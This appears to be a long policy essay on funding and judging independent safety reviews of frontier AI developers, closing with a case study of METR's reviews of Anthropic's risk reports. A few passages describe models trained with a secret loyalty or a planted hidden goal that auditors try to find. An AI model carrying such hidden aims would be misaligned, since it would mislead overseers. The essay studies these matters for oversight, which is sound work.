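Open-weight models also come from developers, including Google and Meta, so a reviewer of Google who relied only on Gemma would still be using Google's model. Running a downloaded copy stops the developer from changing the model or reading the prompts, but it doesn't remove any bias from the model's training.

Some open-weight models may also have learned from the output of closed ones, a practice called distillation. If Claude's answers helped train an open-weight model, that model might share Claude's mistakes even though another company released it. Reviewers usually can't check this because most companies publish the parameters but not the training data.

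The K2 Team released its training data, including about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the programs that produced the data. Reviewers can search the data for output from the developer they are reviewing. But K2-Horizon found only about a third of the mathematical flaws, so reviewers who want this transparency currently have to use a considerably less capable model. A reviewer could also measure the overlap directly by comparing which known flaws each model misses and applying the joint-miss formula given earlier.

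Open models miss subtle flaws, which is a more serious problem, but closed models miss them too. On average, the 11 models in the K2 Team's test found 50% of the flaws in formal results but only 35% of the places where the text claimed more than the mathematics showed. Such overclaims are also common in AI safety papers, so a person should read the abstract and conclusions whichever model the reviewer chooses.

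Using a rival developer's model creates a conflict of interest, because the rival may gain customers from a harsh review. Any resulting bias is more likely to cause false alarms than missed flaws, which are harder to correct. As with self-preference, the bias matters less if the model only lists possible problems for a person to check. Rivals can also share an interest in making the whole industry look safe.

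### Calibrating with planted flaws

To find out how much its tools miss, a reviewer can plant flaws in sound reports and count how many the tools find. Suppose it plants 50 and they find 40, a detection rate of $\hat p=0.8$. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

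With $n=50$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is about 67% to 89%. The Wilson interval also gives sensible answers at the extremes. If the tools found all 50, it would be 93% to 100%, whereas the simplest textbook formula would give 100% to 100%.

Fifty flaws are too few to compare different kinds of flaw. If the set contains ten statistical errors and the tools find eight, the range for statistical errors alone is 49% to 94%. The formula also assumes that each flaw is a separate test, but the reviewer learns little more from five copies of the same coding mistake in one report than from one copy.

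Reviewers should also run the tools on clean reports, because a tool that flags every report will catch every flawed one. If 10 of 100 reports contain a serious flaw, a tool that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will raise 17 flags, only eight of them correct. Zubeldia and colleagues found that false alarms were especially common in mathematics. When leading AI reviewers raised a mathematical objection to a clean paper, the objection was clearly false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

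"Clean" reports may contain real flaws, though. The model in Dong's test of reported results flagged 12 of the 74 clean items, and eight of those flags correctly identified mistakes Dong had made when preparing them. A reviewer who didn't read the flags would have counted those eight as errors by the model.

The prompt affects both how often a model flags correct code and how often it catches defective code. Dong asked a model to check scientific code using two prompts. The first presented the whole research problem as the task. The second named the one step the code was supposed to perform and gave the wider problem only as background. With the second prompt, the share of correct code that the model flagged fell from 69% to 36%, but the share of defective code it caught also fell, from 88% to 73%. A reviewer should therefore publish both rates with the prompt that produced them.

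### Flaws that nobody planted

Tools that catch 80% of planted flaws may not catch 80% of naturally occurring ones. The test includes only flaws that someone thought to plant, so it may leave out problems such as a missing control group.

Dong's tests on ordinary programming tasks suggest how large the difference can be. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs without being told to make mistakes, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Terra caught an average of 10.7% of them in one reading and 30% in eight, but over those eight readings it also flagged 16% of correct programs. These were hard cases, since the visible tests had already removed the obvious failures. In many of the cases that Terra and two other models missed, the task description hadn't made clear what the program should do.

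To estimate how often the tools catch natural flaws, a reviewer needs a random sample of real reports that the tools passed. Suppose the tools flag 20 of 100 AI-written reports, and experts confirm serious flaws in 12 of those. The experts then read 40 of the 80 unflagged reports, chosen at random, and find serious flaws in three. That suggests about six flawed reports in all 80, so the tools caught roughly 12 of 18, or 67%. Because the sample is small, the tools could plausibly have missed anywhere from three to 13 flawed reports, which would put the detection rate between 48% and 80%.

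The experts shouldn't know which reports the tools flagged, because they would probably search those reports harder. The experts will miss some flaws too, and any flaw that both they and the tools miss makes the tools look better than they are. Reading all 60 reports would cost $36,000, at four hours per report and the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers.

Every natural flaw the experts find can go into the next calibration set. The reviewer should keep that set off developers' systems so that future models can't train on the answers.

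### Software reviewers already use

Reviewers don't have to write all of this software themselves. UK AISI's *Inspect* is a free, open-source framework for testing language models. It handles prompts, multi-turn conversations and the tools a model may use, and it can have one model grade another's answers. The reviewer still has to choose the grading model, so Inspect doesn't remove the problems of bias and shared errors.

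Inspect is widely used. According to UK AISI, METR calls it "absolutely central" to its evaluations and has built its own open-source platform on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo Research replaced its own framework after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating work. A companion library, Inspect Evals, had more than 90 ready-made tests by September 2025, and Manifund lists AISI, METR and CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, among its users.

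UK AISI has published other tools for parts of the procedure. Its *Science of Evaluations* page includes a statistical framework for testing how reliable grading models are. According to UK AISI, its optstop software, also open-source, keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops when they are precise enough. This could save a small reviewer a lot of computing.

Transluce, one of the reviewers in OpenAI's November pilots, makes Docent, which uses language models to search and summarize records of what AI agents did. A reviewer with a thousand transcripts could use it to decide which ones to read. As with Inspect, the choice of model matters, and people should also read some transcripts that the search didn't select.

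CrossAudit, the system Dong tested, combines several steps of the procedure. It requires the checking model to come from a different company than the model that wrote the work, and runs scripts before calling the checking model. It logs every model call and issues a receipt that ties each approval to the exact files it covers, so an outsider can later confirm that nobody changed the recorded findings. CrossAudit is a working product, but there seems to be no published case of a safety reviewer using it.

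Because reviewers share tools, if Inspect scored some answers wrongly, METR, Apollo and AISI could all make the same mistake. The field also relies on very few maintainers. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, founded Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri as well. Because the code is open, reviewers can check it, fix it and keep their own copies. They can also rescore a small sample of results with a script that doesn't use Inspect.

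A public body could run a review model for many reviewers to share, but this is still only an idea, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for it. The body could host a fixed version of a large open-weight model, publish the model's detection and false-alarm rates, and spare small reviewers the work of running it. AISI and CAISI have jointly tested Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so public institutes have some experience with models of this size. The host would need rules against reading reviewers' prompts, especially if it also regulated the developers. It should also offer models from at least two families, or every reviewer who used the service would miss the same problems.

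## Public, pooled and insurance-based funding

A developer that hires its own reviewer both chooses and pays the reviewer. Taxpayers, a compulsory fund or an insurer could take over one or both roles, but developers and politicians could still regain influence as the money passes to the reviewer.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Who chooses the reviewer | What the reviewer is paid for | Where influence can return |
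|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government, which employs the staff | A year's work | Ministers can cut the budget, and developers can refuse access |
| Public grants and computers | Taxpayers, sometimes with gifts from developers | Whoever awards the grants | The project in the grant | Grantees want renewals, and the program may want more gifts |
| Levy | Developers, by law | An independent fund | Completed stages of a review | Developers can lobby over the fee and object to reviewers |
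| Liability insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | Helping the insurer price and reduce risk | Developers can look for a more lenient insurer |

### Government institutes

Britain's AISI gets its budget from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will be worth 16% less in real terms than the 2025/26 budget. DSIT says the funding reflects plans to maintain AISI's current operations, but AISI may have more models to test each year.

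No developer has a role in this chain until AISI asks for a model, and then either the developer or another government can refuse. AISI had four years of planned funding when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it.

The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The clearest public figure for its funding comes from a June 2026 House discussion draft, which would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to ArcaMax. This isn't CAISI's current budget, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The draft would also end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment, which would make it easy for a future Congress to close the center.

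CAISI would also collect fees from the independent verification organizations it licensed. It would run the licensing system for these organizations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. If CAISI kept the fees, it would have some reason to license more organizations and to hesitate before revoking a license.

The European AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside, including advice from METR on loss-of-control risks. The Office, rather than the developer, chooses and pays the adviser. But METR can advise on how to assess a risk without seeing any particular model, so this contract doesn't show that public funding can get a reviewer access to a developer's models.

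### Grants and public computers

Governments can also fund reviewers they don't employ. AISI's Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems act as intended. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that £5.6 million from OpenAI and support from Microsoft and others had brought the project's total funding to over £27 million, so OpenAI contributed about a fifth.

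Because OpenAI's money passes through a public program, a researcher with a grant doesn't have to negotiate with the company. AISI now has the conflict of interest, because it tests OpenAI's models and may hope for another contribution. The amount is modest, about 9% of AISI's annual budget, and nothing suggests that it has affected a test. AISI could reduce the risk by keeping its fundraising and testing staff separate.

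The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has a similar separation. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly, but Kalkar and colleagues note that its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. Even with such separation, someone with an Alignment Project grant who later reviews OpenAI should disclose that OpenAI helped fund the program.

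Public computers would help some reviewers much more than others. They would save little in the earlier example of checking 100 AI-written reports, because most of the bill was for running the developer's own model, which reviewers can't run on a public computer without permission. Even on rented processors, reading the reports with an open-weight model would cost only about $620.

The savings would matter more for research like that of Chen and colleagues, which used a small open-weight model. Repeating the half-hour training run for all 1,601 methods would take about 800 processor-hours, or roughly four days on a machine with eight processors. At the $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier, this would cost about $3,200. A university group with no computing budget could check every result on a public machine and would need only the code and data from the developer.

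Whoever runs the machine could still influence the work by favoring projects that suit the government or by leaving a review in the queue until after the model's release. A grant should therefore specify how many computing hours the reviewer gets and by what date. If the program runs partly on credits donated by developers, it should also tell reviewers whose credits they are using and on what terms.

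### A levy on developers

Companies, rather than taxpayers, can pay for independent reviews of their products. US drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe. Kalkar and colleagues want AI developers to pay for verification on the same principle, without choosing the reviewer or influencing the result.

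Under this design, a law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, including how many model families a developer has, how much they change and how complex the assessment is. A fund administrator would collect the money. It would operate under the body that decides which reviewers qualify, but it would be governed separately, with no role for reviewers or developers. A public body would approve the fees and budget, and an independent auditor would check the accounts every year.

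Reviewers would bid for each job by submitting a plan for what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bidders without the necessary skills, staff or security, and would compare prices only among the rest. If several reviewers qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The administrator would pay at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment, provided that qualified people did the work and followed the plan. Reviewers would earn nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures, and the administrator wouldn't see the findings.

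Even a small levy on developers' revenue could raise a lot of money. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. A 0.1% levy on that figure would raise $65 million a year, close to the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months. But annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year. If Anthropic's revenue had doubled at a steady rate over the previous 12 months, its actual sales for those months would have been about $47 billion, and the levy would have raised about $47 million.

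Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund into five accounts. The shares below are invented.

| Account | What it pays for | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned reviews | 60% | $39.00 million |
| Protected reserve | Replication, incidents and retests | 15% | $9.75 million |
| Methods and new entrants | Shared tools, training and skills tests | 10% | $6.50 million |
| Public reporting | Published summaries across reviews | 5% | $3.25 million |
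| Administration | Assigning work, security, appeals and audits | 10% | $6.50 million |

If a review takes six people eight weeks, their pay would come to about $365,000 at the midpoint of METR's advertised salary range. Doubling that to cover computing and other costs gives $730,000. The core account could fund 53 such reviews a year, but this would require about 55 full-time reviewers, more people than METR employs in total. A 0.1% levy on one company could therefore raise more than the field can spend well at first, and the fund might have to put a larger share into training new reviewers.

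A levy based on revenue also gives the fund a financial interest in the developer's success. If a damaging finding cut Anthropic's sales by 10%, the fund would lose $6.5 million a year. Kalkar and colleagues mostly avoid this by basing the fee on workload, but developers would then have a reason to argue that their models need less testing.

Developers could also influence the choice of reviewer through objections. Under the design, a company may challenge an assignment if it documents a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. That is a reasonable right, but most experts in a small field have some tie to a developer or one of its competitors. If six organizations qualify and a developer gets four of them disqualified, it has come close to choosing its own reviewer. The committee should publish how many objections each company makes. It should also apply the same standard to ties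 that would make a reviewer too lenient, which the developer has no reason to report.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar fund, which an independent nonprofit would run with input from industry. The fund would also accept philanthropic donations, which would make it less dependent on developers. Industry input needs limits, however. A developer can usefully explain what a test would involve, but it shouldn't help decide which tests the fund pays for.

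Precedents support only parts of these designs. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board charges companies compulsory fees and can enforce payment, but it uses the money to oversee auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and can either choose the reviewer or let the firm choose.

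A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of work by its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The board has still needed further contributions to continue. The closest test of central payment combined with central selection is the Gujarat pollution experiment, which also relied on repeat checks. The protected reserve could pay for such checks on AI safety reviews, and neither the developer nor the original reviewer could veto them.

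### Fees under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill also known as the FRONTIER AI Act, would have the Commerce Department charge large developers a compulsory fee to cover the cost of running a register of them. None of that money would go to reviewers.

The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The largest, defined as those that over three years have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether those frameworks are adequate. The bill would bar developers from paying auditors based on their findings, and would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Verification organizations would have to report their funding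 sources. These rules would prevent the most direct conflicts of interest, but each developer would still choose and pay its own reviewers.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this approach. It argues that reviewers will fear losing their licenses and will want a good reputation, because no developer wants a reviewer that is "slow or incompetent" or charges more. But a developer could also prefer a reviewer that is fast, cheap and lenient.

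The threat of losing a license is a stronger safeguard, provided the Commerce Department can recognize bad work. The bill lets the department order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings but doesn't require a minimum number. Congress could make the selection of reviewers independent by having the department assign them and expanding the existing fee to cover the cost. In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so Congress may still have time to amend it.

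States may not be able to try a levy if the bill passes unchanged. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits and verification. A compulsory payment for reviews would probably count as such an obligation.

### Insurers with money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI has republished AI Frontiers' proposal to require liability insurance instead of letting developers hire their own verifiers. The developer would pay a premium to an insurer, which would assess the risk itself or hire someone to do it. If the assessment were too optimistic, the insurer could lose its own money.

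Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would use up the whole policy. The insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year. If a lenient reviewer puts the chance at 1%, the insurer may charge $10 million a year too little. The insurer therefore has a reason to replace that reviewer, while a developer would have a reason to keep it. The *FRONTIER Act* provides much less of this financial pressure because it would protect licensed verification organizations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

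Trout (2026) explains in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can also refuse to cover a company that doesn't meet a safety standard, charge careful companies less, monitor customers during the policy and reject claims from those that break its terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but finished the underlying research before joining and without its funding.

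Trout's most striking example is nuclear power, where insurers had estimated by the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000. This suggests that people assess rare disasters more carefully when they would have to pay for them. But this is only one industry, and reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

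Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. Trout is more optimistic because insurers can test AI systems fairly cheaply and some cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously.

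Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work unless the law also makes developers liable for harm. An insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough review if victims can't win in court.

Limits on coverage can also make a review worth far less to an insurer than to society. Suppose the disaster in the example would do $100 billion of damage. A review that led the developer to halve the risk would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage a year but save the insurer only $10 million. The insurer wouldn't pay more than $10 million for the review, even though it would be worth up to 100 times as much to society.

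Insurers also want to minimize claims, which isn't always the same as minimizing harm or informing the public. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer could similarly commission an honest review and keep it secret. A law that required insurance would therefore also need to require publication of the main findings.

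Developers can regain control by choosing a lenient insurer or owning one. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, which lack the independence to check their parent companies. Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. No single developer would control the board, and each would have a reason to watch the others because it would share their losses. But the developers who own the mutual might all prefer to keep an embarrassing finding quiet. Trout suggests that if the industry doesn't form a mutual, the government could require coverage and more or less force insurers to provide it through a joint company.

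An earlier proposal by Trout (2024) combines insurance with a levy. Developers would pay a government program a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the effective computing power it used. Independent experts would do safety research and model the risks. The fee would be easier to set than an ordinary insurance premium, but two developers with equally large training runs would pay the same amount even if only one had good safeguards.

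### Political dependence

Public money removes the developer's control over a reviewer's income, but it gives some control to a government, which has its own interests in AI companies. In April 2026, Britain set up a £500 million fund for British AI firms, according to SecurityBrief UK's *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). This is more than twice AISI's planned budget for the four years from 2026/27. The conflict of interest would be most direct if AISI had to judge a company the fund had backed. It matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, though a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain might still dislike a harsh report on one of them.

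Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a different conflict of interest in the United States. A model could have a secret loyalty, meaning its training makes it favor a particular person or institution. Government evaluators have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but the executive branch has less reason to look for loyalty to itself. The executive branch also has influence over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each, and other departments control export licenses for chips and bring antitrust cases.

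This argument is about incentives and isn't evidence that any official has asked for such a model. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own evaluator, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. This evaluator could ask questions that the Commerce Department might avoid. But Congress stopped funding the original office in 1995, so moving an evaluator out of the executive branch wouldn't protect its budget.

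More government funding also cannot make up for an institute's poor access to models. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that succeeded had the model's parameters and training data, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

A reviewer can protect itself from political pressure by having several funders and fixed multi-year grants. Suppose it spends $10 million a year and has four funders, each giving $2.5 million a year under a four-year agreement. A single funder can then remove at most a quarter of the budget. If one agreement expires each year and no funder renews, the reviewer would still have $7.5 million in the first year after the first agreement ended, $5 million in the second and $2.5 million in the third, which would give it time to publish its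 work and look for other money.

Having several funders protects a reviewer less if they would all leave for the same reason. Three departments of one government might make cuts after the same election, and three foundations might depend on the same rise in technology shares. A combination of government money, a levy and a foundation with no AI investments would be safer, because a finding that threatened one source of funding would be less likely to threaten the others.

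The grant agreements also have to be binding. AISI's budget covers several years, but DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that doesn't deliver what it expected. A government could instead put an outside reviewer's whole grant into a trust at the start, and the trust would pay the reviewer on fixed dates without any minister being able to stop the payments. Because the government would give up some control over public money, it should still be able to recover the funds for fraud or for work the reviewer never did, but not because it disliked the findings.

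## Judging the independence of a published review

Readers can judge a published review's independence by comparing what the reviewer disclosed with what a good disclosure would contain, and they can lower their confidence in its independence where something is missing. Some reviewers may not think to mention how they got the job, so a gap isn't proof of a hidden tie.

### What existing standards ask for

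*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that reviewers publish a standard set of facts with their results. An audit card states who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, dating from 2023 to early 2025, on how much they disclosed, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). Selection and pay had the lowest average score, 0.15, and access averaged 0.35. Only three reports disclosed anything about selection or pay, and AI developers wrote all three. The seven reports from Apollo, METR and government safety institutes scored zero for selection and pay.

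The scores measure how much a reviewer discloses, not how independent it is. A reviewer that explained why nobody had checked its work would get full marks for that part of the card.

Other standards put conditions on the reviewer or the developer.

| Standard | Whom it binds | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit Cards | Nobody, as it is a proposal | Disclosure of the "selection process" and "compensation", among other facts | Whether the disclosed arrangement is acceptable |
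| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | Independence, access and transparency, with enough time for the work (often 20 business days or more) | What to do if a developer won't agree |
| California's SB 813 | Organizations that want a state designation | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Whether any developer hires them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | That they "retain a third party" for an annual audit and publish a summary | How to stop developers choosing lenient auditors |

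According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to AEF-1, making it another case of reviewers helping to write the standards for reviewers.

The two state laws address different parts of the problem, so an organization could satisfy the California agency that awards the designation and still have a commercial reason to please the developer that hires it in Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues add that a companion California bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which should at least make them easier to look up.

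An organization's independence can also change between reviews. It might earn its designation in January and sign a consulting contract with a developer in June, so a reader still has to check the terms of the particular review.

### Seven things to look for

| What to find out | Adequate disclosure | What should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Who decided, how, and how often the reviewer has worked with this developer | The developer chose, and nobody explains why it chose this reviewer |
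| Who chose the question | The agreed scope, including topics the developer ruled out | Conclusions that go beyond the scope |
| Who chose the evidence and tools | What the reviewer requested and didn't get, and which AI models it used | The developer picked the samples, or its own model judged them |
| Who paid | Cash and credits, in dollars and as a share of the reviewer's resources | A vague statement that the developer "supported" the work |
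| Who could stop the work or the report | Any right to cancel, veto or delay, and whether the reviewer could announce that this had happened | A veto over conclusions, or a right to cancel in secret |
| What the developer removed | Which conclusions depend on the missing material, and whether the reviewer objected | A general notice that the report omits confidential information |
| What the reviewer couldn't check | A list of claims it accepted on the developer's word | No such list, especially after a short review |

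It helps to read a review's appendix on process before its summary, because the appendix often describes the restrictions. The reviewer's website may also help. METR, for example, labels each of its published evaluations "Partnership" or "No company involvement". A recent list had 19 partnerships and three evaluations with no company involvement, all of them tests of open-weight models from Chinese companies. If a row is still blank, the reader can email the reviewer and ask.

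A review's scope is especially important. MINT Research reports that OpenAI and the investigators agreed to exclude how the agents' behavior "arose during training" from the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. The investigators' report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but its lack of findings about training is not evidence that OpenAI trained them well.

Scope also limits how long a finding stays useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Claude Mythos Preview, so citing it as reassurance about Mythos would be a misuse.

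### METR's May review of Anthropic

This review is a good test of the procedure because METR depended on Anthropic in several ways and still criticized its report. METR accepted that the risk of these models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's models were already too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so its argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that this was unlikely, with a "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

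METR said the survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was skeptical of such surveys anyway, because its own experiments had shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

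The sample size was a smaller objection, but it still matters. After Anthropic followed up, 15 employees gave the reassuring answer and one never answered directly. Even if those 15 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to about 18% of their colleagues could have disagreed without any of them appearing in the sample (at 95% confidence).

METR also found two gaps in the argument itself. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set the direction, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other fields, such as biology, without justifying that assumption. METR thought the assumption was probably right but lacked the expertise to investigate it in depth.

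Anthropic answered METR's questions and supplied more evidence privately. METR found this evidence meaningful but still needed evidence from outside Anthropic to accept the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its account of the survey question. These edits would resolve two of METR's objections, but not the larger ones.

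METR had these ties to Anthropic at the time:

- METR had signed a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information and could also veto the entire review.
- Anthropic gave METR free tokens and access to models, though no payment.
- A METR researcher had recently spent weeks inside Anthropic testing how it monitors its AI agents, as METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes. METR published the results on March 26, in the middle of the review.
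- METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.
- Anthropic was taking part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which came out 11 days after the review and which METR hoped to repeat.
- METR's staff might want to work at Anthropic one day.

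METR disclosed the veto, explained that it was still piloting the process, and stated that Anthropic had removed nothing. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. These are good disclosures, but the review doesn't explain how METR became the reviewer, state the value of the free tokens, or describe the reviewers beyond calling them a small team. METR could have protected the reviewers' privacy by describing their backgrounds as a group, an approach Staufer and colleagues accept.

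### The November follow-up

METR published two documents about Anthropic on November 5. One reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported on a much deeper investigation.

Anthropic told the public in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The confidential version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was a factor just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the confidential report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97,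 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording matters because Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. A reviewer with only the public report could not have discovered how close the private estimate was to the threshold.

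For the longer investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, so the estimate can't show which side of its threshold Anthropic is on.

| What to find out | May review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and question | METR chose which claims in Anthropic's report to rate | Anthropic invited METR, which looked at the speed of progress, AI's contribution and possible bottlenecks |
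| Evidence | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Most of the internal data METR requested, and about 15 interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics |
| Payment | None, but METR received free tokens from Anthropic | None, but Anthropic supplied tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis |
| Power over the report | Anthropic could veto it or redact it | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
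| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What METR couldn't check | Whether AI research gives early warning for other fields; follow-up conversations, beyond Anthropic's summaries | A small amount of data that Anthropic considered too sensitive |

METR's choice of evidence should lower confidence a little, because its main public figure, a 1.9-fold increase since October 2025, uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of model ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR published these less tidy results, which should restore some confidence. It presumably also used its Anthropic tokens on Claude, so Claude would have helped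 analyze data about how much Claude speeds up research. A reader should check which parts of that analysis were rechecked by people or other models.

METR's standards seem consistent across the two reviews. In May it objected to a survey that made the risk look low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in an informal poll that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and that METR dismissed the poll in November as very weak evidence. A reviewer that wanted to alarm people would have made more of that number. METR had also recommended in May that Anthropic track measures such as algorithmic efficiency, and by November METR was examining such data.

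But the public can't examine most of it. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic made heavy cuts, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to disclose that it had lost evidence and which conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Both disclosures are adequate, but the November one makes clear that readers mostly have to trust METR's judgment.

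Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a plausible safety argument, but the cuts also protected Anthropic's business shortly before its planned stock market debut. Readers can't tell how many of the cuts safety alone would have justified. A regulator or Anthropic's board could judge this by reading the full report, which is why Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive unredacted versions.

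Anthropic could also let someone other than its managers choose the reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What published criticism proves

METR's reviews show that a reviewer can publicly criticize a developer it depends on for access, tokens and permission to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but allowed it. Readers can't tell from the reviews what METR left out or chose not to ask.

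Suppose an entirely free reviewer would publish serious criticism in 60% of its reviews, and a timid one would withhold half of its serious criticism, publishing it in 30%. If a reader initially thinks the two types are equally likely, one critical review raises the probability that the reviewer is free to 67%, and three in a row raise it to 89%.

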